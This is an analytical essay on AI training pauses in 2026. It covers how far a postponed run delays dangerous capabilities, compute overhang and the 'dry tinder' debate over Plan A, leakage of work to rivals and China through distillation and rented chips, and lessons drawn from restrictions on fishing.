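Research improves software efficiency, but each further improvement is harder to find. The amount of research depends on how many experiments the company can run and how well it chooses them. The production function above relates the number of experiments to compute and coding labour, with a median ρ of about −0.16 (a σ of about 0.87). As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at choosing experiments, which speeds up research further.

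In such a model, postponing one run affects only training compute, and only temporarily. Software efficiency keeps improving throughout the six weeks, and so does the AI labour that helps improve it. The delay to dangerous capabilities may be even shorter if research has sped up by the time they are close. At five times today's speed, a gap that would take ten days to close now would take two. Lifland's estimate is consistent with Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial, because Amodei was counting the time until Anthropic starts its next run. That start can be delayed by the full six weeks even if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later than they otherwise would.

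A net delay of two to three days out of 42 implies an offset of 93% to 95% under the net delay formula. A large part of that offset comes from experiments and RL that would have continued anyway, so most of it is not displacement. The freed chips add only modestly to this work, roughly on the scale of the two extra days of research in the earlier example.

One simplification makes the original model understate the delay a training halt would cause. The model multiplies all the training compute a company has ever used by the current efficiency of its software, so a new algorithm improves even runs that finished years ago. But a company benefits from a new algorithm only by training with it, and some changes require training a new model from scratch, which a pretraining pause prevents. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the most important algorithms need scale, the understatement could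 be larger than Lifland and his colleagues believe. But even a delay three times as long as they estimate would be little more than a week.

Lifland compares the postponed run with Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for AI research. If Anthropic kept to this rule for as long as AI was taking over its research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The wait has a larger effect because it reduces research labour with each new model, while the postponed run happens only once and does not reduce that labour.

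### Why limits on training compute miss some of these methods

Several governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need closer attention. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than a set number of operations. The rule is convenient because regulators can measure compute more easily than danger, and models trained with more compute are usually more capable.

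A threshold based on the compute used to train one model can miss abilities that come from elsewhere. Pistillo and Villalobos examined American and European rules as they stood at the end of 2024 and found that it was sometimes unclear whether later fine-tuning counted. A distilled model benefits from the compute used to train its teacher, which may not appear in its own total. A developer can also enlarge an existing model and continue training it, so that much of the earlier work carries over to the new model. The threshold also excludes inference, so it doesn't reflect how long a model computes on each question.

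They recommend counting more of this compute and adjusting the totals for what a model inherits. This is harder than adding up the operations in one run, because the savings from reuse vary from case to case and the available estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. Inference is especially hard to count, because the same model can use very different amounts of it for different customers, and the developer may not know in advance how much they will want.

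So far, these thresholds have mostly triggered reporting and testing. If a government used one to slow AI development, the gaps would matter more, because companies would likely move the freed chips to methods the threshold didn't count. A limit on all the compute a company uses for capability research would also cover RL, data generation and small experiments. It would not cover algorithms that get more out of the same compute, but the scale-dependence that Gundlach and colleagues found would make this gap less serious, since many of the best algorithms would be of limited use without a larger run.

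## Is the lost progress made up before or after the pause?

A pause can also shift capability research to before or after it. A company that expects a pause can speed up its work beforehand, and when the pause ends it can resume with more chips and better algorithms than it had when it stopped. The extra compute is modest after six weeks but could be enormous after several years. Some researchers fear that after such a long pause, AI would advance faster and more dangerously than if nobody had paused.

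### How chips pile up during a pause

Compute overhang is compute that accumulates during a restriction and that developers can use as soon as the restriction ends. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger explains the worry about overhang with an imaginary five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chipmakers keep improving their chips during the ban. When it ends, companies can train models with far more compute than before, so capabilities rise very fast, perhaps in a single jump, until they reach the level they would have had without the ban. If the ban covers only large training runs, the software overhang that Lifland describes adds to this rise.

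The size of the overhang depends on how fast the largest runs were growing. If their compute grows by a factor of g each year, a run that starts t years late can be g^t times as large as the company had planned. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* put g at about 4, and Epoch AI now puts it at about 5. With g at 5, a run that starts six weeks late can be about 1.2 times as large (5^(6/52)), and one that starts a year late can be five times as large.

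The extra 20% only restores the old trend, because a run planned for the later date would have been that large anyway. The company also needs 20% more chips to finish the larger run in the same time. Without them, a 100-day run would take 120 days, and the model would arrive 62 days late instead of 42.

The fivefold rate may not last. Using spending figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI thought it could continue for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share of their compute. OpenAI's total compute, measured by spending, was growing only about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a company has about 10% more compute after six weeks and 2.2 times as much after a year.

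### Four possible outcomes

More chips do not guarantee that a company recovers the lost progress. The table shows four outcomes of a one-year pause, assuming that the largest training runs had been growing fivefold a year. Sizes are relative to the postponed run, which is set to 1.

| Outcome | Size of the first run after the pause | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting delay | 1 | Companies stopped buying chips, or need the postponed model before they can build a larger one |
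| Partial catch-up | Between 1 and 5 | Some new chips arrived, or companies cannot yet use all of them well |
| Full catch-up | 5 | Chips and money arrived on schedule, and companies can skip a model without harm |
| Overshoot | More than 5 | The pause brought in extra compute, for example because rivals invested more to win the race at its end |

Run size is a proxy for capability here. Better algorithms from experiments during the pause could improve any of the four outcomes. In the formula for net delay, the offset is zero for a lasting delay, 100% for full catch-up, and above 100% for overshoot.

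Even if AI progress later catches up fully, the world has weaker models for a year, which leaves time to strengthen defences. But capabilities then rise suddenly, giving safety researchers little time to work with the newest models and society little time to get used to them. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that time is most valuable shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what to guard against. By that argument, a pause that adds a year early on but takes a year from this later period is a net loss.

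### Why a larger run may not recover the lost time

A company that skips a model loses what it would have learned from building it. Stein-Perlman expects a very large run to go better if the company had done a run a tenth as large a year earlier. The skipped model would also have earned revenue, attracted investors and staff, shown how people use it, and helped with research. A company that jumps straight to a run five times as large also has fewer chances to catch a mistake like Kaplan's before it wastes a lot of compute.

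Investment may fall too. Epoch AI expects investors to expand compute in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns before paying for the next step. A pause that delays a product therefore delays evidence of those returns. Each tenfold step also adds roughly a year between planning a model and releasing it. A very large power plant takes two to three years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Some projects are much faster: xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But engineers must still install, connect and test the chips before tens of thousands of them can work together on one run.

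Because of these lead times, catching up is easier after a short pause than after a long one. During a six-week pause, the chips that a company ordered a year earlier still arrive, so the first run afterwards could well be as large as the old trend implies. If a pause lasts years, or nobody knows when it will end, companies may cancel orders and chipmakers may put off new factories. The overhang would then be smaller, and returning to the old trend could take years.

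### The debate in 2023

In 2023, some people opposed a pause on safety grounds because they expected a jump in AI progress when it ended. They thought it might be safer to let AI advance while developers were already using most of the compute they could get, since a shortage of chips would keep progress smooth.

Stein-Perlman thought this was greatly overstated. A jump happens only if the restriction ends suddenly or companies evade it, and only if they can then catch up quickly. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival's breakthrough. But governments might also keep the law or loosen it gradually. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive, create no overhang. Stein-Perlman expected something between full catch-up and a lasting delay, but did not know where in that range. The speed of catch-up also matters to a leading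 company, which would lose little of its lead by pausing if it could catch up quickly.

Heninger looked for evidence in several hundred graphs of other technologies. They came from two collections, one with 135 entries, mostly on cost and output, and one with 21 case studies of technological progress. He looked for cases where an outside cause paused steady progress, which then grew rapidly back to the old trend because an input had kept improving. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

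The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and did not properly resume until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose very fast for two years after a jet-powered car broke the record, but progress stopped again just short of the pre-war trend.

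The graph for optical cables looked even more like an overhang, with a pause and then a full return to the trend, but the cause was technical. Engineers needed three improvements at once to reach the next generation of cable. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began in 1920. That does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper to make, although Heninger could find no good data on cost.

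He concluded that there were no good examples of overhang, and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if it resumed at all. He suggested that this is because governments rarely lift a ban completely, investors and talented people move to other fields, and chips improve more slowly when some of their biggest buyers need fewer.

The finding is weaker than the number of graphs suggests. Few of these technologies were interrupted from outside while their main input kept improving, and rapid progress did follow in the clearest case, the fast cars. Accumulated equipment can also speed up a technology that nobody has paused. The World Wide Web spread quickly because many people already had computers and modems, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Heninger's reasons also fit long bans with an uncertain end better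 than the pauses of 2026, in which the companies kept their chips and intended to resume.

### The "dry tinder" objection

The argument returned in 2026, after the AI Futures Project recommended Plan A, an agreement between the United States and China. In the project's *AI 2040* (2026), the agreement delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Tom Davidson criticised the plan that July in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. The plan would hold back AI software from about 2030 while the number of chips kept growing, and he compares the chips to dry tinder piled up near a fire.

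Davidson calculates from the plan's own figures that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then collapsed, all this compute would speed up an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast:

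Speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ of the increase in compute)

A 100-fold increase makes the explosion 5², or 25, times faster, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033. A 10,000-fold increase makes it 5⁴, or roughly 600, times faster, so it would take less than a day in 2040.

Better software would add to the danger. Companies would have to publish their new algorithms, and an international body would forbid the use of the riskiest ones. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden algorithms almost at once. More and more countries and companies would also have enough compute to try this, and each would have a reason to go first for fear that another would.

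A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objected that a year cannot shrink to a day, because some steps take time however many chips a developer has. For example, a researcher might have to wait a week for the result of one experiment before designing the next. If such waiting made up only a tenth of the year and everything else ran 600 times as fast, the explosion would still take about 37 days. This is a strong objection to the most extreme figures, but five weeks would still give governments very little time to respond.

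Davidson says the harm depends on what would have happened without the plan. If an intelligence explosion was almost certain to kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented the explosion, the agreement could create a new danger. The elasticity σ matters again here, because the worse AI labour is as a substitute for compute, the more difference a huge stock of chips would make.

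In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project writes that the risk of a very fast takeoff after an agreement dissolves led it to propose "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would put nearly all its data centres where the other could destroy them, and its chips would need regular permission from the other country to keep running. The AI Futures Project considers this mechanism less important for a slowdown in the United States alone, which it expects to gain at most about a year.

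Davidson doubts that the threat would work. The other country would have to notice a violation and destroy the data centres within days, so a government that spent a few days deliberating might be too late. It would also have to be willing to attack, knowing that it would probably lose its own data centres in return.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI progress and later resuming it in a worse position would be a blunder. The position could worsen if a large stock of unused chips builds up, or if more rivals become able to use them. But a pause can also improve the position. OpenAI found and fixed flaws in its defences during its September halt, and a company that resumes with better security may be safer even if it also has more chips.

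### Hurrying before a pause

A company can also make up for a pause before it starts. If it knows the date, it can bring a training run forward and postpone work that the pause allows, such as small experiments. It can also produce training data in advance. The AI Futures Project lists this among the main weaknesses of a rule that all compute must go to outside customers. Fishing fleets have similarly hurried before a closure.

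If training compute grows fivefold a year, a run that starts six weeks early to get ahead of the pause is about 17% smaller than planned and uses less mature algorithms. But a company that finishes a model before the pause can use it for research throughout the pause, unless the rule also restricts internal use. A rule that exempts runs already under way would give companies even more reason to start early.

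How much companies can hurry before a pause depends on how much warning they get. OpenAI had almost no warning before its halts in 2026, while Anthropic chose the date of its own delay and could have prepared. A law usually takes months to pass, which would give every company time to prepare.

### Restarting gradually or limiting the stock of chips

A government could prevent a sudden jump by lifting its restrictions slowly. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises over time. Suppose a one-year pause has left the largest runs at a fifth of their trend size, and the trend keeps rising fivefold a year. If the ceiling also rises fivefold a year, developers stay a year behind. If it rises tenfold a year, the gap halves every year and developers catch up in about 2.3 years. Without a ceiling, they might catch up with their first run. After a six-week pause, a gradual restart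 would make little difference, because the first run could be only about 20% larger than planned.

Plan A includes a restart of this kind. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States and China would raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. He warns against raising it too slowly, because such agreements tend to break down. The plan assumes that a country could hide about 1.5% of its compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project with that much compute could reach an intelligence explosion in a little over a decade.

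A ceiling limits how developers use their chips, but the chips can still accumulate, and developers could use them all at once if the agreement failed. Davidson therefore leans towards stopping the construction of data centres and chip factories first, and letting AI advance slowly through better software. Governments could allow more chips later if that turned out to be safer, but few would agree to destroy data centres they had already built. The AI Futures Project would prefer progress to come mostly from compute. Davidson concedes that this would let developers use large models with readable reasoning instead of smaller ones with hidden reasoning. Better software is also more likely than better hardware to leak to secret projects.

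A commenter on *AI 2040* suggested going further and dismantling the chip industry, which they thought would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips could give its owner a large advantage if others had few. Even a much milder limit would leave fewer chips for serving customers.

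## Does the work move to other companies and countries?

Rivals can take over some of the work that a paused company puts off. They may win its customers, hire its staff, rent its chips, attract its investors or build data centres where no restriction applies. How much they gain depends on how quickly they can do each of these things and how much they relied on the paused company's progress.

### How fast customers, staff, chips and money can move

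Customers can switch models within weeks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. Lower prices are another reason to switch. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, performs near the frontier and costs 40% less. But a pause in training leaves existing products on the market, so customers have little reason to leave until the next model is late.

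Staff take months to move, and few go to China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones and have less compute for experiments. These figures are from years when American companies were growing fast. A long halt might make researchers more willing to leave, but most would find a better-paid job at a nearby rival than in China.

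A rival can use leased chips as soon as it takes over the lease. Amazon expects to fall short of customers' demand for compute this year and next, so 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues that someone else, usually an American customer, buys any chip that China cannot. However, parts of Asia had spare capacity after new American rules restricted Chinese renting of chips in November 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. For a pause of a few weeks, notice periods matter more than demand, because the pausing company will want its chips back before a rival can take over the lease.

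Anthropic's investors did not rush to sell when it postponed a pretraining run. WPXI reported that the shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the postponement, although the company's listing documents had warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* noted. The rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the documents had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A delay is riskier for smaller companies. Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and need a steady supply of new models to raise money, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

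Data centres are the slowest to move, and they stay in place after a restriction ends. The clearest example is the Malaysian state of Johor, where developers built large sites whose tenants are probably Chinese companies that cannot import the best chips. Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added computing power equal to about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips between January and October 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

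### Why a slower leader can slow its followers

All these channels increase leakage, but it can also be negative, because followers learn from the leader. They read its papers, hire its former staff and copy its proven products. Epoch AI describes how a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Waiting is also cheaper. Companies that sell training data often give one customer exclusive use for a time, and AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* attributes part of the Chinese labs' lag to waiting for that exclusivity to end.

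Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is the most discussed way for work to move to other companies and countries. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, and a follower can skip much of that trial and error by training on the solutions their models found. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, raising the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. The article suggests that Chinese developers may briefly progress faster than American ones but will not overtake them.

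Suppose a company cuts its capability research by 12 units, and a rival that wins some of its customers adds 4. If followers then lose the equivalent of 6 units because they have fewer new models to copy, leakage is (4 − 6)/12, or about −17%. The followers may still use as much compute as before, so this effect appears only if research is measured by the progress it produces.

The effect also takes time to appear, because a follower half a year behind still has plenty to copy when the leader stops. Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, in the middle of its pretraining delay. Chinese developers will be without the postponed model only in the months when it would otherwise have been on sale.

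### How far behind would China be on its own?

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, tried to estimate this dependence in December 2026. It started from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Without American help, China's lag would be those seven months plus the time it gains by following the American frontier.

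The estimate of X comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. IFP calculated that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, including chips that the Chinese companies rent abroad. If capabilities grow with compute as they have in the past, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. IFP then used DeepSeek's distillation experiments and a few other clues to estimate that distillation shortens this lead by about 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that China is 6–7 months behind and would be 13–14 months behind without distillation.

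80,000 Hours describes distillation as worth four times as many chips, which fits these figures, because a fourfold advantage is half of a sixteenfold one on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling of the advantage is then worth 3.25 months:

Lead from compute = 3.25 months × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

ChinaTalk applies its estimate to two ways of slowing down. In the first, the United States restricts what companies put into AI research, for example by limiting their compute or their use of AI to automate the work. ChinaTalk expects this to eliminate much of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Under the formula, if American companies permanently halved their compute, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8 and the lead from compute would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still reduced that lead by 6.5 months, they would remain about three months ahead. If they cut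 their compute by three quarters, they would have no lead.

In the second scenario, companies keep building models but test them for longer before releasing them. If following American models saves Chinese developers about six months, holding those models back for an extra six months would roughly cancel that advantage. The gap between the best models each side has built may then stay the same or even widen, although the gap between released models would shrink for a while.

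ChinaTalk acknowledges that evidence on distillation is scarce and that other estimates of its value vary widely. It says following is probably worth more than 6.5 months, since followers also benefit from cheaper data, published ideas and theft. It also says the real gap is about two months wider than the measured one, because American companies keep models in-house for longer before release. This wider gap doesn't fit the other estimates. If China is really nine months behind, then either following is worth only four months or China would be more than 15 months behind on its own.

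Other estimates lend less support than they seem to because they are linked to IFP. Saif Khan's figure in Hindustan Times, that the gap could almost double without distillation, comes from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, which ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* calls an IFP spin-off. 80,000 Hours also relies on IFP. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical, arguing that most distillation uses a model to clean up existing data, which many models can do, and that the campaigns Anthropic has exposed probably had very mixed results. Moonshot attributes the gains in Kimi K3 to a new design and denies that they came from distillation.

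The effect of an American slowdown on Chinese developers depends largely on how efficiently they use their own chips. If they get more out of each chip than American companies do, less of their progress comes from copying, and the slowdown would affect them less. ChinaTalk doubts that they are more efficient, because a company with more compute can run more experiments and should find more ways to improve efficiency.

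Better defences against copying would also weaken the case for delaying releases. Anthropic says its new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the measures keep working, Chinese developers will fall further behind whether or not American companies delay releases, and a delay will do less to hold them back.

### The argument that a lone pause gives away the lead

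The best case against a long one-sided pause is in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of those in authoritarian states, above all China. If they slowed more, projects that had not slowed would take the lead, and the caution of the companies that paused would no longer protect anyone from the most powerful models. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already argued in June that a company pausing alone would achieve much less than several pausing together.

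This argument holds even without leakage, because a rival that continues at its old speed still catches up with a company that stops. Anthropic kept its model Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, and Amodei later estimated that the company had given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic could have lost that part of its lead even if its rivals did nothing differently.

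A pause uses up a larger share of an American company's lead over its American rivals than of its lead over China. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to 12 months at most, compared with a few months between American rivals. A six-week pause is therefore about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The loss is smaller still if Lifland is right that postponing the run delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. The larger American companies also depend less on copying than Chinese companies do, because they have the chips to do their own research. In the 2026 pauses, Google and Meta were a more immediate threat to Anthropic's position than any Chinese company.

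The lead over China would matter far more in a slowdown lasting years. Lifland thinks making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and would probably require an agreement with China. He would still pause AI research first, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume, as slowly as possible, only if negotiations failed. The Chinese government has shown little interest so far. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* describes how both governments rejected Amodei's call in September, and the state newspaper China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit".

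The usual figure for the lead is also a poor guide to how long a pause could safely last. It measures how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now, but the safe length of a pause depends on how long Chinese developers would need to reach today's American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes these as the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps. The forward-looking gap has to be forecast. It could be shorter than six months, because copying takes few resources, or longer, because Chinese developers have so few chips.

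Catching up is also easier than overtaking. ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, Chinese media reported that he thought distillation could at best keep closing the gap with Claude and was unlikely to overtake it. But his ban also suggests that in a pause of several years, developers with nothing left to copy might have to do more research of their own, and some are clearly capable of it.

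### What chip controls did to Chinese developers

The closest test of how developers behave when compute is scarce began in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese companies have since shifted effort towards more efficient methods and towards using chips elsewhere, as a paused company might.

DeepSeek became the best-known example of efficiency in January 2025. BGR's *DeepSeek isn't as great as it seems* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that it had come close to American models seven to 10 months older at much lower cost. He told ChinaTalk, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year anyway. At that rate, a model would cost two to three times less after seven to 10 months, so any developer could have expected much of DeepSeek's saving just by waiting. Amodei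 favours export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but his explanation fits the later evidence, since Chinese models have remained close behind American ones without passing them.

More efficient algorithms have not removed the need for chips. In 2026, DeepSeek admitted that it could not offer its V4 Pro model to most customers because it lacked the hardware, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project told The Cipher Brief, in *Export Controls Backfire*, that developers at the frontier need both efficient algorithms and raw compute and cannot substitute one for the other.

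Many of the missing chips were in other countries. ChinaTalk's study of remote access estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s, about as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The study describes these figures as illustrative, and an April estimate by the same team put the rented share of all compute at more than a third. IFP estimates, according to Mint, that nearly a quarter comes from renting and another fifth from smuggling.

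The controls slowed Chinese developers but never left them far behind. Mozilla estimated that by September 2026 the best models with publicly available weights, many of them Chinese, were about 4.4 months behind the best closed ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That is less than Amodei's figure of seven to 10 months for early 2025, but Mozilla promotes open models, and it measured the length of tasks that models can complete, whereas Amodei compared their general performance.

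In November, the United States cut off much of Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. Foreign data centres now need a licence for their chips if they give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional 10% of rented compute that the rule actually stops will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The rule may already be delaying releases. Zhipu (Z.ai) had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but it may now come out in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot's major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it loses all its overseas compute, according to Lin in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Tencent's president has also said that its model training will slow. Tom's Hardware reported that the gap between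 US and Chinese models could reach nine months, partly because of the crackdown on distillation.

These controls are relevant to a pause because they show that developers will go to great trouble to find compute elsewhere, and that a rule covering one country's territory can miss a large share of it. They are weaker evidence on whether rivals would pull ahead of a leader that stopped, because Chinese developers had a faster American industry to learn from throughout. The latest widening of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the chip rule and the defences against distillation arrived at about the same time as the American slowdowns.

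### What rivals did during the pauses of 2026

Some rivals kept going or sped up while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed. In August, when OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's approach with Meta's. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last, Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

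Companies plan large models and order the chips for them many months ahead, so the timing alone doesn't show that Google and Meta were exploiting the pauses. Google would have had to start work on Gemini 4 well before OpenAI's September halt, and it released Neon 12 days before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay. Companies also release models so often that some releases will coincide with any pause. In the same week in June that Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown, Google released a small open model and Meta launched a business assistant. Anthropic released two powerful models five days after the call.

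The pauses and the releases may also share a cause. AI was improving quickly across the industry, which gave Google better models to sell and OpenAI and Anthropic more reason to worry about theirs. To show that the pauses made rivals work faster, researchers would need the rivals' training schedules and chip orders from before and after each announcement. If a rival brought a training run forward or ordered extra chips in response to a pause, that would be evidence of leakage.

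Customers don't seem to have moved in large numbers, although the only comparison available is crude. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models, four of the six most-used models were Chinese in April 2026, before any of the training pauses. In August, during OpenAI's first slowdown, seven of the top 10 were. Those shares are almost the same, but they reflect developers who care a great deal about price, and they measure usage rather than revenue. Between May and September 2025, companies that keep their weights private received 96% of the revenue from models on OpenRouter.

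In late November, Tom's Hardware still listed Anthropic's Fable 5.2 as the best publicly available model on a widely used index, with 65 points against 47 for the leading Chinese model. Customers therefore had little reason to leave Anthropic over a postponed training run that had not yet affected them. They may have more reason later in 2027, if a rival releases a better model before Anthropic finishes the delayed one.

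## What happened when fishing, farming and emissions were restricted?

The AI pauses of 2026 were few and short, and the companies published little about them. Governments have restricted fishing, farming and carbon emissions for decades, and economists have measured how much of the restricted activity moved elsewhere. Fishing is the closest comparison because regulators often limit effort (the number of boats or their days at sea), much as a government might limit chips.

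### Limits on boats and days at sea

Fisheries scientists commonly describe a catch with a simple formula:

Catch = catchability × effort × stock

The stock is the amount of fish in the water, and catchability is the share of it that one unit of effort removes. A limit on days at sea restricts only effort. A boat owner limited to 100 days a year can still raise catchability by fitting a stronger engine, towing a bigger net or hiring a better skipper. This gradual rise is called effort creep or technological creep.

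*Technological development in fisheries management*, a review of changes in electronics, nets, engines and deck equipment, estimates that catchability rises by an average of 3.2% a year. At that rate, rising catchability would cancel out a 10% cut in days at sea in a little over three years, and a 50% cut in 22. Palomares and Pauly drew on more than 50 studies and estimated a lower rate of about 2% a year, according to SeafoodSource's *Study technological creep doubles commercial fishing capacity every 35 years pressuring stocks*. Pauly told the University of British Columbia that most fisheries scientists overlook this gradual increase because they do short studies and count only things like the number of boats.

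Many of the improvements are hard to regulate one by one. In *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality*, Marchal, Andersen and colleagues found that Danish and French trawlers had gradually begun to tow two nets side by side. They also found that catch rates could depend heavily on things that usually weren't recorded, such as crew size and the length of net used per day.

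These rates include all technical progress, and many owners would have bought a fish finder even without a limit on their days at sea. The rates therefore measure how quickly an effort limit becomes less effective, but not how much of the creep the limit caused.

A compute cap restricts one input in the same way, and better algorithms raise what a company gets from each unit of compute, much as better gear raises catchability. But algorithms improve far faster than fishing gear. If they become twice as efficient every eight months, as Whitfill and Wu assumed, they would offset a halving of a company's compute in eight months, compared with 22 years for a halving of fishing effort. However, Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the best algorithms give their full benefit only in large training runs, so a compute cap would also limit some of the gains that offset it. A fish finder, by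 contrast, works just as well on a boat that goes out less often. Gains in fishing are limited for a different reason, which is that better boats deplete the stock and then catch less per day.

### Limiting the catch instead

A regulator can also limit the catch. Peru did this in its anchoveta fishery, the largest in the world. It used to close the season once the whole fleet had caught a permitted total, so every owner wanted a bigger and faster boat to get a larger share before then. Seasons became shorter, and the processing plants had to handle sudden surges of fish, which reduced the quality of the fishmeal. In 2009, Peru gave each vessel its own quota. Owners with a guaranteed share gain much less from a faster boat.

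A World Bank account in Andina's *WBG: In Peru, fishing less anchoveta pays off* reports that the health of the stock, the quality of the fishmeal, working conditions and profits have all improved since then. The account compares conditions before and after, with no similar fishery as a control, and the anchoveta population varies widely with sea temperature. The World Bank is also not neutral, since it had proposed such a reform in 1992 and later committed $330 million to a loan partly meant to pay for it. The better fishmeal is probably the easiest improvement to credit to the quotas, because it follows directly from a longer season.

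Peru's experience suggests that a limit on the total catch can protect a fish stock but still leave owners racing one another, while individual limits remove most of the reason to race. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on capabilities, like the shared ceiling in Plan A. Inspectors can weigh fish on the quay, but they have no comparable way to measure capabilities, and they can test a finished model only after the company has built it. Total compute is easier to measure, but it is an input to capabilities rather than a direct measure of them.

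### Fishing harder before a closure

Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California, to commercial fishing on 1 January 2015. McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite tracking of fishing boats from 2012 to 2016 to test whether fleets rushed to fish there before the closure. They treated 1 September 2013 as the date fleets were first warned, because the earliest mention of a full closure appeared in Google search data then. Their control was the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, 500 to 1,000 kilometres away, where boats caught the same species under similar rules.

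Fishing in the future reserve and the control area followed almost the same course until August 2013, then rose only in the future reserve. Before the closure, fishing there increased by 130% relative to the control area. This extra fishing equaled the amount the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

It is surprising that anyone could fish more at a profit, because competition in open waters should already have brought in boats until another day's fishing earned nothing. McDermott and colleagues suggest that some fleets had something close to ownership, through access rights or because they knew these waters best. Each fleet's share of the extra fishing roughly matched its earlier presence there, which fits that explanation.

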